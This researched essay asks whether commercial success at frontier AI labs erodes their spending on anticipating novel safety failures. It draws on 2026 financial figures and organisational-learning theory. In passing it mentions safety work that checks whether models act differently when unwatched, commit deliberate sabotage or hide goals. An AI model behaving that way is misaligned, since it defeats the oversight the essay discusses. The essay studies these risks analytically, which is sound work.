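# Whether commercial success at frontier AI labs erodes investment in anticipating failure

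## What the question asks, and how the leading AI labs earn and spend

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also run frontier labs. Researchers who study organisations have found that success tends to strengthen whatever a firm was already doing and weaken its search for what might go wrong. If AI developers follow the same pattern, the labs that do best commercially should invest less over time in looking for failures that nobody has seen yet. That is hard to check, partly because "success" and "erode" each have several meanings, and the labs' own figures show success or erosion in some senses but not in others.

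### Safety foresight and product safety

Safety foresight is work to find and prevent serious failures that have not yet happened. One example is testing, before release, whether a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Another is checking whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave differently if it had reason to think nobody was watching.

Product safety is work on faults that customers or regulators can already see, such as a chatbot giving self-harm instructions to a distressed teenager or inventing legal citations. This work can matter a great deal, and the distinction doesn't make it less important than anticipating failure. The difference is how quickly anyone finds out whether the work was worth the money. When a chatbot stops inventing citations, complaints fall within weeks and law firms renew their subscriptions. If the virus testing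 succeeds, nothing happens, so a manager deciding on next year's budget can't easily tell whether the testing prevented harm or the danger was never real.

Some work is hard to classify as either product safety or foresight. Software that monitors an AI agent may catch it deleting a customer's files today and catch deliberate sabotage by a later model. The same work can also change category over time. Blocking a new kind of attack counts as foresight until criminals have used a model for it, and then as product safety. A lab can therefore report a growing safety effort while its foresight work doesn't grow, and most published totals don't separate the two.

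### Revenue, profit and valuation

"Success" can mean revenue growth, profit, or a high valuation (the price investors put on the whole company). These can differ widely, as they do at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.38 billion to $16.96 billion for the three months to 30 September 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, by the trade journalist Rijo (2026), takes these figures from the prospectus that the company amended before selling shares to the public. Yet over the same quarter Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of debts. Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss: it used $5.0 billion worth of computing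 power on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and it booked a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without the donation charge, the quarter would show an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and the charitable charges, was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

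The net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion over nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so does what the company owes its lenders, and its accountants record the increase as a loss. Most of the net loss therefore came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly.

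This is why the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, could call Anthropic profitable, based on a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. For the same six months, the accounts show an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. All three figures are correct, but the net loss is close to useless for judging what a lab can afford to spend on safety. Cash flow and the operating result are better guides.

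Valuation moves even more freely. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, when it was still telling them to expect its first profitable quarter (Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). In November it listed on the stock market at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). On the first day of trading, the shares touched $114.99, briefly putting the company above $2 trillion, and were back near $95 by early afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The business itself had not changed during those hours. On 3 December the shares reached a record $118.86, and a Chinese business daily put the company's total value at $1.57 trillion (每日经济新闻 (2026), *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*). With the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure, that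 price would give about $2.1 trillion, so the two totals probably don't count the same shares.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is not publicly listed, so its figures come from investor documents and people who have seen them, which makes them less reliable. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put its annualized revenue at $50 billion, down from the roughly $70 billion given in earlier reports. The best available account of its third quarter is *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which collects reporting from several newspapers. Revenue was $10 billion, almost three times the level of a year before, and the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss omits $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to a Chinese financial site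 citing the Wall Street Journal (金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026)). Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. Despite these losses, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Deutscher (2026) wrote in November in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
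|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $6.7bn | $10bn |
| Growth on the quarter before | 144% | 47% | 18% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The Anthropic columns come from Nolan and the OpenAI columns from Dina. The revenue gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

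Anthropic is more successful than OpenAI by revenue or margin. But a lab's managers may respond more to trends than to levels, and in the third quarter the trends favoured OpenAI. Its growth sped up and its losses shrank relative to revenue, while Anthropic's growth slowed and its margin slipped. Anyone testing whether success erodes safety work has to choose a measure of success before looking at what the labs did, because someone choosing afterwards could pick a measure that makes either company the more successful one.

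### Money to spend, and what it goes on

A lab that makes no profit can still have plenty to spend. Nolan found that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic (2026) reports that in November it received, before fees, about $91.6 billion more from the listing and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Organisational researchers call money, staff or computing power beyond what present operations need "organisational slack". Not all of Anthropic's money is slack, since it has promised to spend some $895 billion over the coming years, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Still, the argument that success pays for safety depends more on slack than on accounting profit, and slack can come from investors as easily as from customers.

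Much of the spending goes on computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gathers estimates of how much the labs use. Anthropic reportedly doubled its computing bill from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, when its operating expenses totaled $10.6 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Some of this computing power serves customers, and the rest, called research compute, goes into developing models. Safety researchers also use research compute, so their share of it is a natural thing to measure, though the labs publish little about it.

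Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, instead get money and computing power from their parent companies, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta, which have very large businesses in search and social media. Neither lab has its own share price. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly five million of Nvidia's H100 chips. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with internal uses such as content recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind, counting the capacity that serves its models to cloud customers, used slightly under half of Google's total. Meta owned around a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's share about evenly between frontier AI and the systems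 that choose posts and advertisements. Meta has since shifted towards frontier AI. Epoch AI calls all these numbers tentative, and the splits within the two companies are the least reliable.

"Commercial success" is also ambiguous for DeepMind and Meta's lab. A good year for search advertising can increase DeepMind's budget without any success by DeepMind itself, and a lab that sells little can still get more chips because its parent company fears falling behind. The parents' results are little help in judging whether a lab's own success changes its habits, but more useful for studying whether money from elsewhere leads to more safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI are better suited to the main question, and most of the financial evidence concerns them.

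### What would count as erosion

Investment in foresight could erode in three ways. A lab could devote fewer researchers or less computing power to it than before. The investment could shrink as a share of some total. Or it could grow in amount, and perhaps even in share, but more slowly than the danger from the models.

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of research compute and gives 10% to safety. A few years later, it has 500 units and gives 6% to safety, or 30 units. Safety's share has fallen by two fifths, but the amount of compute it gets has tripled. Research compute for everything else has grown from 90 units to 470, a little over fivefold.

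The tripling and the drop from 10% to 6% both describe the same lab correctly. People who believe that profits pay for safety will cite the tripling, while those who believe that success reduces investment in foresight will cite the drop, since it shows where the lab chose to put its new resources.

When a lab is growing quickly, the amount of compute it spends on safety can rise even as safety's share of research compute falls. If research compute grows fivefold, the share can fall from 10% to 2% before the amount shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If its research compute grew at the same rate, a safety share that began at 10% could have fallen to 0.6% with no cut in the amount. A rising amount is therefore weak evidence that a lab has kept its priorities, although a falling amount in such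 a period would be very strong evidence that it had not.

The safety share can also mislead. Some safety work does not need to grow with the lab. A test for dangerous knowledge of biology takes roughly the same work to design whether a million people use the model or a billion, so a careful lab could let its safety share fall for good reasons. The share also depends on which total is used. A lab that devotes 6% of its research compute to safety might be devoting 2% of its total compute and 15% of its research staff, and a lab that wants to look diligent will quote the highest figure.

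The most important measure is whether the work keeps up with the risk. In the invented example, suppose the lab's newer models need three times as much checking as the old ones. Then 30 units is just as adequate as 10 units was. If they need five times as much, the lab is 20 units short despite tripling its effort. There is no agreed unit for how much checking a model needs, so claims about adequacy rest on judgement. The view that rivalry is the real cause is most plausible on this measure, because competition can push every lab to release stronger models sooner, which raises the need for foresight faster than any one lab feels able to meet it. But crowding out would also produce a shortfall, so telling the two explanations apart would take evidence about timing, such as whether labs cut back when they are winning or when a competitor draws level.

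The difference between foresight and product safety complicates all three measures. In the earlier example, a lab's safety compute rose from 10 units to 30. If 8 of the original 10 units went to foresight and all 20 new units went to addressing faults customers had complained about, foresight still gets 8 units. Its share of research compute has fallen from 8% to 1.6%, even though the lab can truthfully announce that it has tripled its safety compute.

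People who think success crowds out foresight expect a lab that is winning customers to put its new chips and staff into products that already sell, because those returns are quick and visible. People who think profits pay for safety expect a lab with money to spare to take on work that may show no return for years, and a struggling lab to cut that work first. The rivalry view is that a lab's own success makes little difference, and that foresight suffers when the lab's leaders fear a competitor will beat them.

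## The view that success crowds out the search for failure

The idea that success weakens foresight comes mainly from James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford University, and colleagues who studied with him how firms learn from experience. They wrote decades before today's AI companies existed, and safety was rarely their subject. They asked why capable firms so often keep improving a familiar product or method after a better one has appeared. They concluded that sensible learning from results can cause this, even when no one is greedy or stupid. If they were right, managers at a frontier lab could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still underinvest in anticipating one.

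### Quick returns and slow ones

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished two kinds of activity that draw on the same money and staff. Exploration is the search for new possibilities, including experiments, risk-taking and play. Exploitation is the refinement and use of what an organisation already does well. A firm needs both. If it only explores, it pays for experiments but never gets good enough at anything to profit from them. If it only exploits, it can get stuck with a method that works well but isn't the best available.

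March argued that exploitation has a built-in advantage over exploration. The returns to exploration are less certain, come later, and often go to people far from those who did the work. A sales team that improves its pitch sees the effect in next month's orders, while a researcher who tries a new approach may have nothing to show for years, and another department or company may collect the benefit. So a firm that sets budgets by what has worked keeps seeing clear, good results from exploitation and unclear or bad ones from exploration. Its spending can shift toward exploitation without anyone deciding against exploration. The shift then reinforces itself, because practice raises skill, skill raises returns, and higher returns justify more practice.

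Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, had already named the extreme case a competency trap. A firm gets good results from an inferior procedure and keeps using it, so it gains too little experience with a better one to make using that one worthwhile. Their examples include the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine.

Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Suppose the return from a procedure is its potential multiplied by the firm's skill at it, where 1 is perfect skill. Procedure A has a potential of 10, and the firm's skill at it is 0.8, so A returns 8. Procedure B has a potential of 15, but it is unfamiliar and the firm's skill at it is only 0.4, so B returns 6. Each use of B adds 0.05 to the firm's skill at it. After six uses that skill is 0.7 and B returns 10.5, which is more than A could return even with perfect skill. But a firm that compares present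 returns chooses A's 8 over B's 6 and never uses B.

| Use | Return from B | Return from A, skill fixed at 0.8 | Return from A, skill also growing by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 2nd | 6.75 | 8.00 | 8.50 |
| 3rd | 7.50 | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| 4th | 8.25 | 8.00 | 9.50 |
| 5th | 9.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 6th | 9.75 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 7th | 10.50 | 8.00 | 10.00 |

If skill at A stays at 0.8, a firm that switches to B gives up 3.75 over the first three uses and recovers it by the seventh. If practice would also have improved A, the firm doesn't break even until the eleventh use. The last column also shows why success makes the trap worse. A firm that has perfected A gives up 4 the first time it tries B, compared with 2 before, even though B hasn't changed.

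Firms can sometimes escape the trap. Levitt and March thought they would abandon an old procedure if the new one's potential was much greater. In the example, B would beat A on its first use if B's potential were above 20. Getting better at the new procedure quickly also helps, but fast learning about which procedure to choose makes the trap harder to escape, presumably because the firm drops B after one poor result.

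The trap should be harder to escape when the work is anticipating safety failures than when it is developing an ordinary technology. Someone who keeps working on a better engine eventually has one to show, but a team that gets better at finding hidden failures may have nothing to show, however skilled it becomes.

March thought that too much exploitation harms an organisation in the long run. Fang and Levinthal (2009), in *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, found that the harm can be immediate when a result depends on many earlier steps. In their simulation, an organisation faces ten yes-or-no choices, and only two of the 1,024 possible combinations bring any reward, one much larger than the other. The organisation can change only one choice at a time, so it must pass through many combinations that bring nothing and work out which of them lead towards a reward. Organisations that always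 took the step they currently believed best got smaller rewards, on average, than those that favoured it only mildly. This held even when their beliefs stayed fixed, so the benefit of occasionally taking a different step didn't come from learning more.

Fang and Levinthal compare the problem to Rubik's Cube, where beginners think that completing one side brings them closer to the solution, but it may not. A lab could be making the same mistake if it takes passing all its present safety tests as progress towards safety. Its problem is also harder than the one Fang and Levinthal simulate, in which the organisation at least receives a payoff when it reaches the right combination.

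### How an organisation loses its dissenters

March's 1991 article also includes a simulation in which an organisation stops exploring because its members come to agree too soon. Reality in the simulation consists of 30 facts, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each of the organisation's 50 members starts with a random belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about each fact. The organisation also has a "code", meaning the official beliefs that newcomers learn from manuals, training and colleagues. The code starts with no opinion on any fact.

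In each period, beliefs change in two ways:

1. Members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a member disagrees with it, the member adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁. March calls this socialisation.
2. The code learns from the best-informed members. The simulation picks out the members who are right about more facts than the code is, and finds the majority view among them on each fact. If that differs from the code, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. Here *k* is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it. If *p*₂ is 0.5 and *k* is 3, for example, the code changes with probability 0.875.

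No member observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code is updated to match members who happen to be right, and other members then adopt what the code contains, errors included. March ran each version 80 times to average out chance. If the membership and the facts stay fixed, everyone ends up agreeing with the code about every fact, rightly or wrongly, and beliefs then stop changing. The versions differ in how much members have right by then.

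They get more facts right when members are slow to adopt the code. The best results by far come from slow members and a code that updates quickly, because the code can improve only by drawing on members who disagree with it. Suppose the code's belief about some fact stays fixed. If each dissenting member adopts that belief with probability *p*₁ = 0.9 per period, 99% of them have done so after two periods. If *p*₁ is 0.1, about 35% still disagree after ten. Some of them are right, and the longer they disagree, the more likely it is that their correct beliefs will be incorporated into the code.

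Each member still does better by conforming quickly, since the code is more accurate than the average member. When March mixed fast learners (*p*₁ of 0.9) with slow ones (0.1), the mixed organisation ended up knowing more than a uniform one with the same average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast ones got most of the benefit until everyone agreed. Since dissenters help the organisation but do worse themselves, there is likely to be too little dissent.

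Staff turnover can also provide dissent. March let each member leave with some probability in each period and be replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers know less, on average, than the people they replace. But when socialisation is fast, moderate turnover improves the code, because the code already contains what long-serving members know, and newcomers are occasionally right where the code is wrong. When socialisation is slow, there is already plenty of dissent, so turnover only does harm.

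Turnover matters most when reality changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. With a fixed staff, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then declined to the 50% expected from guessing, because everybody had agreed and nobody was left to correct the code. A perfectly accurate code that stopped changing would be right about 72% of the facts after 20 periods and 56% after 50. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. March warned that turnover would help much less if the organisation picked recruits who already agreed with it.

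The simulation contains no revenue or profit, so it can't show that success causes people to agree. Applying it to a lab whose worried employees are leaving requires a further assumption, such as that a successful company trains newcomers in its own views faster or hires more people who share them. The simulation also picks out the better-informed members automatically. A real organisation can't do this before a rare disaster, so it may keep its dissenters and still ignore them.

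Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, rebuilt March's simulation and found disparities between his published description and the program that produced his results. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting James March (1991)*, counted 3,949 articles that cite his, but found that few scholars had extended the simulation. The simulation is a good explanation of how early agreement could do damage, but it is weak evidence of how much damage such agreement does in real companies.

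### Targets and clean records

The most direct claim that success reduces search comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which Richard Cyert and James March described managers who compare results with a target, or aspiration level. In their account, a firm searches little for alternatives while results are above the target and searches more once they fall below it.

Firms usually adjust their targets in line with past results. Suppose a firm sets each year's target halfway between last year's target and last year's result. Both start at 100, and then revenue doubles every year, to 200, 400 and 800. The targets for those years are 100, 150 and 275, so the firm beats them easily and has little reason to search. If revenue then rises only to 900, the firm still beats its target of about 538, but a firm that aimed to double its revenue would have missed its target badly. Anthropic's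 third quarter of 2026 is similarly ambiguous because its revenue rose while its growth slowed. The theory could predict either less search or more, depending on whether managers were watching revenue or growth.

It also matters what firms search for. A lab that misses a growth target will probably look for customers or cheaper computing power, and has no obvious reason to look for signs that its models might deceive it. *Where to Search?* (2018), an essay on this kind of search, argues that most studies begin with goals too broad to explain why a firm would look for one kind of change and not another. A finding that firms search harder after a bad year is therefore weak evidence that they search for dangers. For a missed target to prompt that search, a lab would need a safety target it could miss. If the target is to have no catastrophes, the lab will miss it only once a catastrophe has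 happened.

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, grouped these problems into three kinds of short-sightedness. Organisations that learn from experience tend to overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

Overlooking distant times means favouring the short run even when doing so endangers later survival. An organisation must build up some kinds of knowledge before it knows what it will need, because once the need is clear there may be no time left to learn. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows what this could mean for AI, using a mathematical model of a lab that divides its computing power between customers, capability research (which makes AI models more powerful) and safety research. In the model, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so what the lab learns early protects it for longer. Under Gan's baseline assumptions,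 a regulator who shifts computing power from customers to safety research should therefore shift relatively more of it early on. In one scenario, doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though these percentages come from assumed levels of risk and are not forecasts. The timing is the more useful result, because a lab that waits for experience to show that safety work is worthwhile will do most of it late.

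Levinthal and March used "distant places" to mean effects outside the organisation, or outside the part of it that makes the decision. The firm that explores pays for its failed attempts, while others can copy what succeeds. Each firm therefore does best by letting others explore, and the industry explores too little. A lab that tries to anticipate safety failures faces this problem in two ways. Rival labs can use the safety research it publishes, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not its customers or shareholders.

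Competent organisations overlook failures because they have few of them. Successful people tend to credit their ability and underestimate their luck, and companies promote successful people. The executives who decide what is too risky have therefore had better luck, on average, than they should expect in future. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety, where serious accidents are so rare that most people who work to prevent them never see one and are likely to overestimate how good they are at prevention.

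A second invented example shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 4% chance. The chance of ten years without an accident is then 82% (0.98¹⁰) for the careful company and 66% (0.96¹⁰) for the careless one. If an observer starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten accident-free years should raise their estimate that it is careful from 50% to only 55%. They would need about 143 accident-free years to be 95% sure. A single accident would be as strong evidence that the company is careless as about 34 accident-free years would be that it is careful.

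Frontier labs have far less experience than this. Three years without an incident would move the same observer from 50% to under 52%. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, but a lab's models become more capable with each release, so even a long safe record with earlier models would be weak evidence about the next one. People inside a company are unlikely to do this arithmetic. They remember that they took certain precautions and nothing went wrong.

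Levitt and March called a version of this error superstitious learning. In very good times almost anything a firm does is followed by success, so the firm credits whatever it happened to be doing. When a lab's revenue grows as fast as Anthropic's has, its level of precaution will look about right whether or not it was.

They mention hypothetical histories as a remedy, meaning accounts of accidents that could have happened but didn't. Much of the work AI labs do to anticipate failure fits this description. Researchers build a situation in which a model could cause harm and see whether it does. This lets labs learn from failures without waiting for real ones, but Levitt and March warned that hypothetical histories introduce errors of their own. An executive who doesn't want to delay a release can always object, and may sometimes be right, that the situation was unrealistic.

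### What the theory predicts for a lab

If this applies to AI developers, work on anticipating failures should get a shrinking share of a lab's research computing power and staff as its revenue grows, even if the amount rises. Product safety should keep its share much better because it gets quicker feedback.

If this view is right, we should expect labs to loosen precautions during quiet periods even without new evidence that their models are safe, because managers will treat each uneventful release as a sign that the last set of checks was excessive. A visible failure would probably reverse this for a while, but most of the new spending would go to preventing the same kind of failure again, since that is where the lab has missed its target.

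The predictions about staff are less definite. Employees who think the lab underestimates a danger should become rarer, as some adopt the official view and others leave. But a growing lab hires many newcomers, who could replace these dissenters. Judging by March's simulation, the outcome depends on how the lab selects newcomers and how fast they absorb its views, so headcounts and resignations alone can't show whether dissent has declined.

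This theory differs most clearly from the rivalry view in what it predicts for a lab that is comfortably ahead. If success is the cause, such a lab should put less effort into anticipating failure, whereas if rivalry is the cause, it should find that effort easier to sustain. The clearest evidence against crowding out would be a lab that gave this work a growing share of its resources in its most successful years, with no accident, law or customer forcing it to.

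Even that might not persuade a determined supporter, because the theory doesn't specify how long success takes to erode the search for failure. March's simulated periods don't correspond to months or years, and the labs have been earning large revenues for only a few years. A supporter could answer every failed prediction by saying that the erosion hasn't started yet, but the theory loses value the longer they have to rely on that answer.

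### Whether safety work counts as exploration

The predictions about budgets depend on the assumption that anticipating failure is a form of exploration. It has the features that March thought made exploration vulnerable, since its returns are uncertain and distant and go largely to outsiders.

Levinthal and March define exploration as the pursuit of new knowledge and exploitation as the use and development of what is already known. Safety work aims to make a system reliable, and March linked reliability to exploitation, arguing that people's performance varies less as they standardise a task and learn its techniques. Much of what safety teams do is exploitation in this sense. A lab that runs the same tests before each release, with the same pass mark, is using a known procedure to get a quick result. Inventing a test for a failure that nobody has seen is exploration, but running that test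 can become exploitation once it is established. Checking whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus was exploration when researchers first worked out how to do it, and by the tenth release it is largely routine.

So the theory shouldn't predict that success erodes all safety work. A successful lab could do routine checking well, because it would have the money to automate it and plenty of releases to practise on. The danger would then be a competency trap within safety work. Staff would become very efficient at testing for known dangers, while their first attempt to test for a new one would be slow and full of false alarms. A manager comparing the two would see a reliable procedure and an unreliable one, just as the firm in the earlier example saw 8 and 6.

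This also limits how far anyone can rely on research about other companies. Wilden and colleagues found that writers who cite March use "exploration" mostly to mean innovation, and seldom connect it with risk-taking, experimentation or discovery. They warn against drawing general conclusions from studies of such different activities, and ask researchers to state which kind of exploration they mean. A study of whether successful firms develop fewer new products doesn't measure whether they try to anticipate disasters. March's reasons for expecting firms to neglect exploration also apply to foresight, in some ways more strongly than to innovation. But this is an argument by analogy, and it covers only safety work that involves looking for something new.

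### Why capability research doesn't suffer too

A stronger objection is that successful AI labs haven't stopped exploring. Gan cites one frontier lab whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The labs keep spending heavily on new models whose abilities they can't fully predict, whereas a company caught in March's trap would be expected to focus on earning more from the model it already has. These companies are therefore bad examples of success reducing exploration in general, and a supporter of the theory has to explain why safety would suffer when capability research doesn't.

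Not all of the 73% is exploration. It covers everything except service to paying customers, so it can include a company's own everyday use of its models. Training a larger model with a familiar method is also closer to refinement than to a search for something new. But the labs do try new methods, so this only weakens the objection.

March's argument depends on how quickly and clearly results come back, and in capability research they come back quickly and clearly. Researchers can measure within days or weeks whether a new training method improves a model's scores, and customers may be paying for the improvement within months. Most of the gain goes to the lab that made the improvement. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He argues that market forces add to the legal incentive to prevent accidents involving a company's own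 products, but add much less incentive to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. He expects AI companies to spend too little on safety research, partly because the costs come early and the benefits spread to others. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though his reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

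Slow feedback can explain why labs neglect safety foresight, but not why they would neglect it more as they become more successful. A lab that was losing customers would also be rewarded sooner for capability research than for safety foresight, and it would have less money for either.

The best reply therefore has to involve something that success changes, most likely confidence. Levinthal and March say that firms that modestly exceed their targets tend to be cautious, while risk-taking rises again with substantial success. They expect a "can do" attitude to be especially common in young, fast-growing organisations, whose managers have learned from experience that they can beat the odds. Such managers would fund ambitious capability research because they expect it to work. The same overconfidence would tend to make them underestimate the dangers, so they would see less need to pay people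 to look for ways the models might fail.

That makes the theory consistent with what the labs spend on capability research. The theory could also be tested, since it predicts that as a lab's revenue grows, its managers will lower their estimates of the danger more than the evidence about its models justifies. Few outsiders can observe those estimates, because executives have commercial and political reasons for what they say about risk in public. Levinthal and March also drew on research about managers in general, and overconfidence may work differently in companies whose founders talked about catastrophe from the start.

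The shortfall may be narrower still, because some safety research makes models more useful. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities, and that safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may both reduce the danger and please customers. Success should favour that kind of research, just as it favours product safety. The work most at risk would be research that can only delay a release or reveal a problem, such as a search for hidden goals in a model that is selling well.

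A lab could also keep paying for foresight but stop acting on it. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) describes simulated companies, run by language models, that faced fifty years of technological change. The experimenters scored how accurately each company saw where technology was heading and how well it chose which part of the industry to commit to. Companies scored higher on foresight than on choice in all 24 periods compared, by 1.88 points on average. Research memos often contained the right idea, but the board dropped it when it didn't fit the current business. In one run, the company kept a method for ranking search results by users' clicks as a research project in 1996, then cancelled it in 1998. If the same thing happened with warnings about danger, safety spending would be a poor guide to whether a lab was still looking ahead. The simulation is weak evidence that this happens, because the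 models' training text probably includes many accounts of companies making this mistake, and the simulated boards may have been imitating them.

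## The view that profits pay for safety

Cyert and March explained in their 1963 book why firms above their targets search less, but they also gave a reason to expect the opposite. A firm with money to spare can pay for projects that its managers would turn down in a lean year. If looking for unseen failures is such a project, a rich lab should do more of it than a poor one. Defenders of the labs' commercial growth add that safety research needs models that are very expensive to train, that business customers want models they can rely on, that a large company has more to lose from a disaster, and that founders and employees can use their shares to fund safety work elsewhere. Most of these four arguments are stronger for product safety than for anticipating failures.

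### Spare money

Organisation researchers call this kind of exploration slack search. It draws on spare resources, isn't prompted by a missed target, and doesn't have to produce results soon. Managers on tight budgets have to ask what each project will return this year, but those with slack can let a few people follow a hunch. Missing a revenue target gives a lab little reason to look for hidden dangers, so slack is more likely to lead to such work.

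*A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (Greve, 2003) tested the idea on shipbuilding firms. Firms with more slack, or spare resources, did more research and development for their size, as the theory predicts. But firms that were performing well did less of it and launched fewer innovations. A successful lab usually has both good results and plenty of slack, so the two findings predict opposite effects on its research. Together they suggest that firms do the most research when they have money but disappointing results. OpenAI, with its heavy losses and willing investors, is closer to that condition than Anthropic is. If funding helps research but profit hinders it, that is a problem for the view that profits pay for safety.

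*Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D* better supports this view. It compares two ways a firm might respond to poor results, gambling on something new or cutting costs. It found that the better a firm performed relative to its peers, the more it spent on research, which fits cost-cutting. A lab that behaved this way would cut research as it fell behind, probably starting with work that had no near-term return. Because the two studies' findings on performance conflict, slack is the firmer part of the argument.

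Too much slack may do harm, though. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations and found that innovation rises with slack up to a point and then falls. They attribute this to slack encouraging people to experiment but making managers less strict about which experiments continue. In a hypothetical example, a department that runs four experiments, 75% of them well chosen, gets three good ones. If it runs eight and 50% are well chosen, it gets four, but if it runs sixteen and only 20% are well chosen, it gets about three.

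Discipline is probably even harder to keep when the work is anticipating failure, because good projects are so hard to tell from useless ones. A rich lab could pay for a great deal of badly chosen safety research without realizing it. Nobody knows where a frontier lab sits on the curve. Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, put the total the company had raised at $141 billion and the amount still on hand at $131 billion, far more than an ordinary corporate department handles.

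All of this evidence concerns innovation in general. *Exploration and Exploitation in Product Innovation*, which also uses shipbuilding data, argues that slack should affect exploration and exploitation differently, since exploration is riskier and less routine. A lab could therefore fit the slack theory by spending its spare money on more powerful models. Only its safety spending, if disclosed, would show whether any of that money went to anticipating failure.

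A lab can have plenty of money and still lack computing power. Anthropic relied on expensive short-term computing contracts in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that it had no idle chips. Chips used by a safety team can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time, and the revenue they could have earned rises with demand for Claude. Commercial success can therefore leave a lab with enough money to hire more safety researchers but too little spare computing power to run all their experiments.

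### Why safety researchers want the most capable models

Defenders of commercial growth also argue that a poor lab can't do the most important safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the best-known statement of the premise, says a major reason the company exists is that "we believe it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems".

The essay gives several reasons for this. The most serious dangers might appear only in models with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic adds that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because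 researchers who want to study a model's internal workings or try different ways of training it need to develop the system themselves.

The essay doesn't claim that customers have to pay for any of this. Whether they do depends on what the models cost. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that training them was far cheaper than "big science" projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's computing bill was reportedly about $6 billion. Few charities or governments would pay that every quarter, and private investors will do so only if they expect customers eventually.

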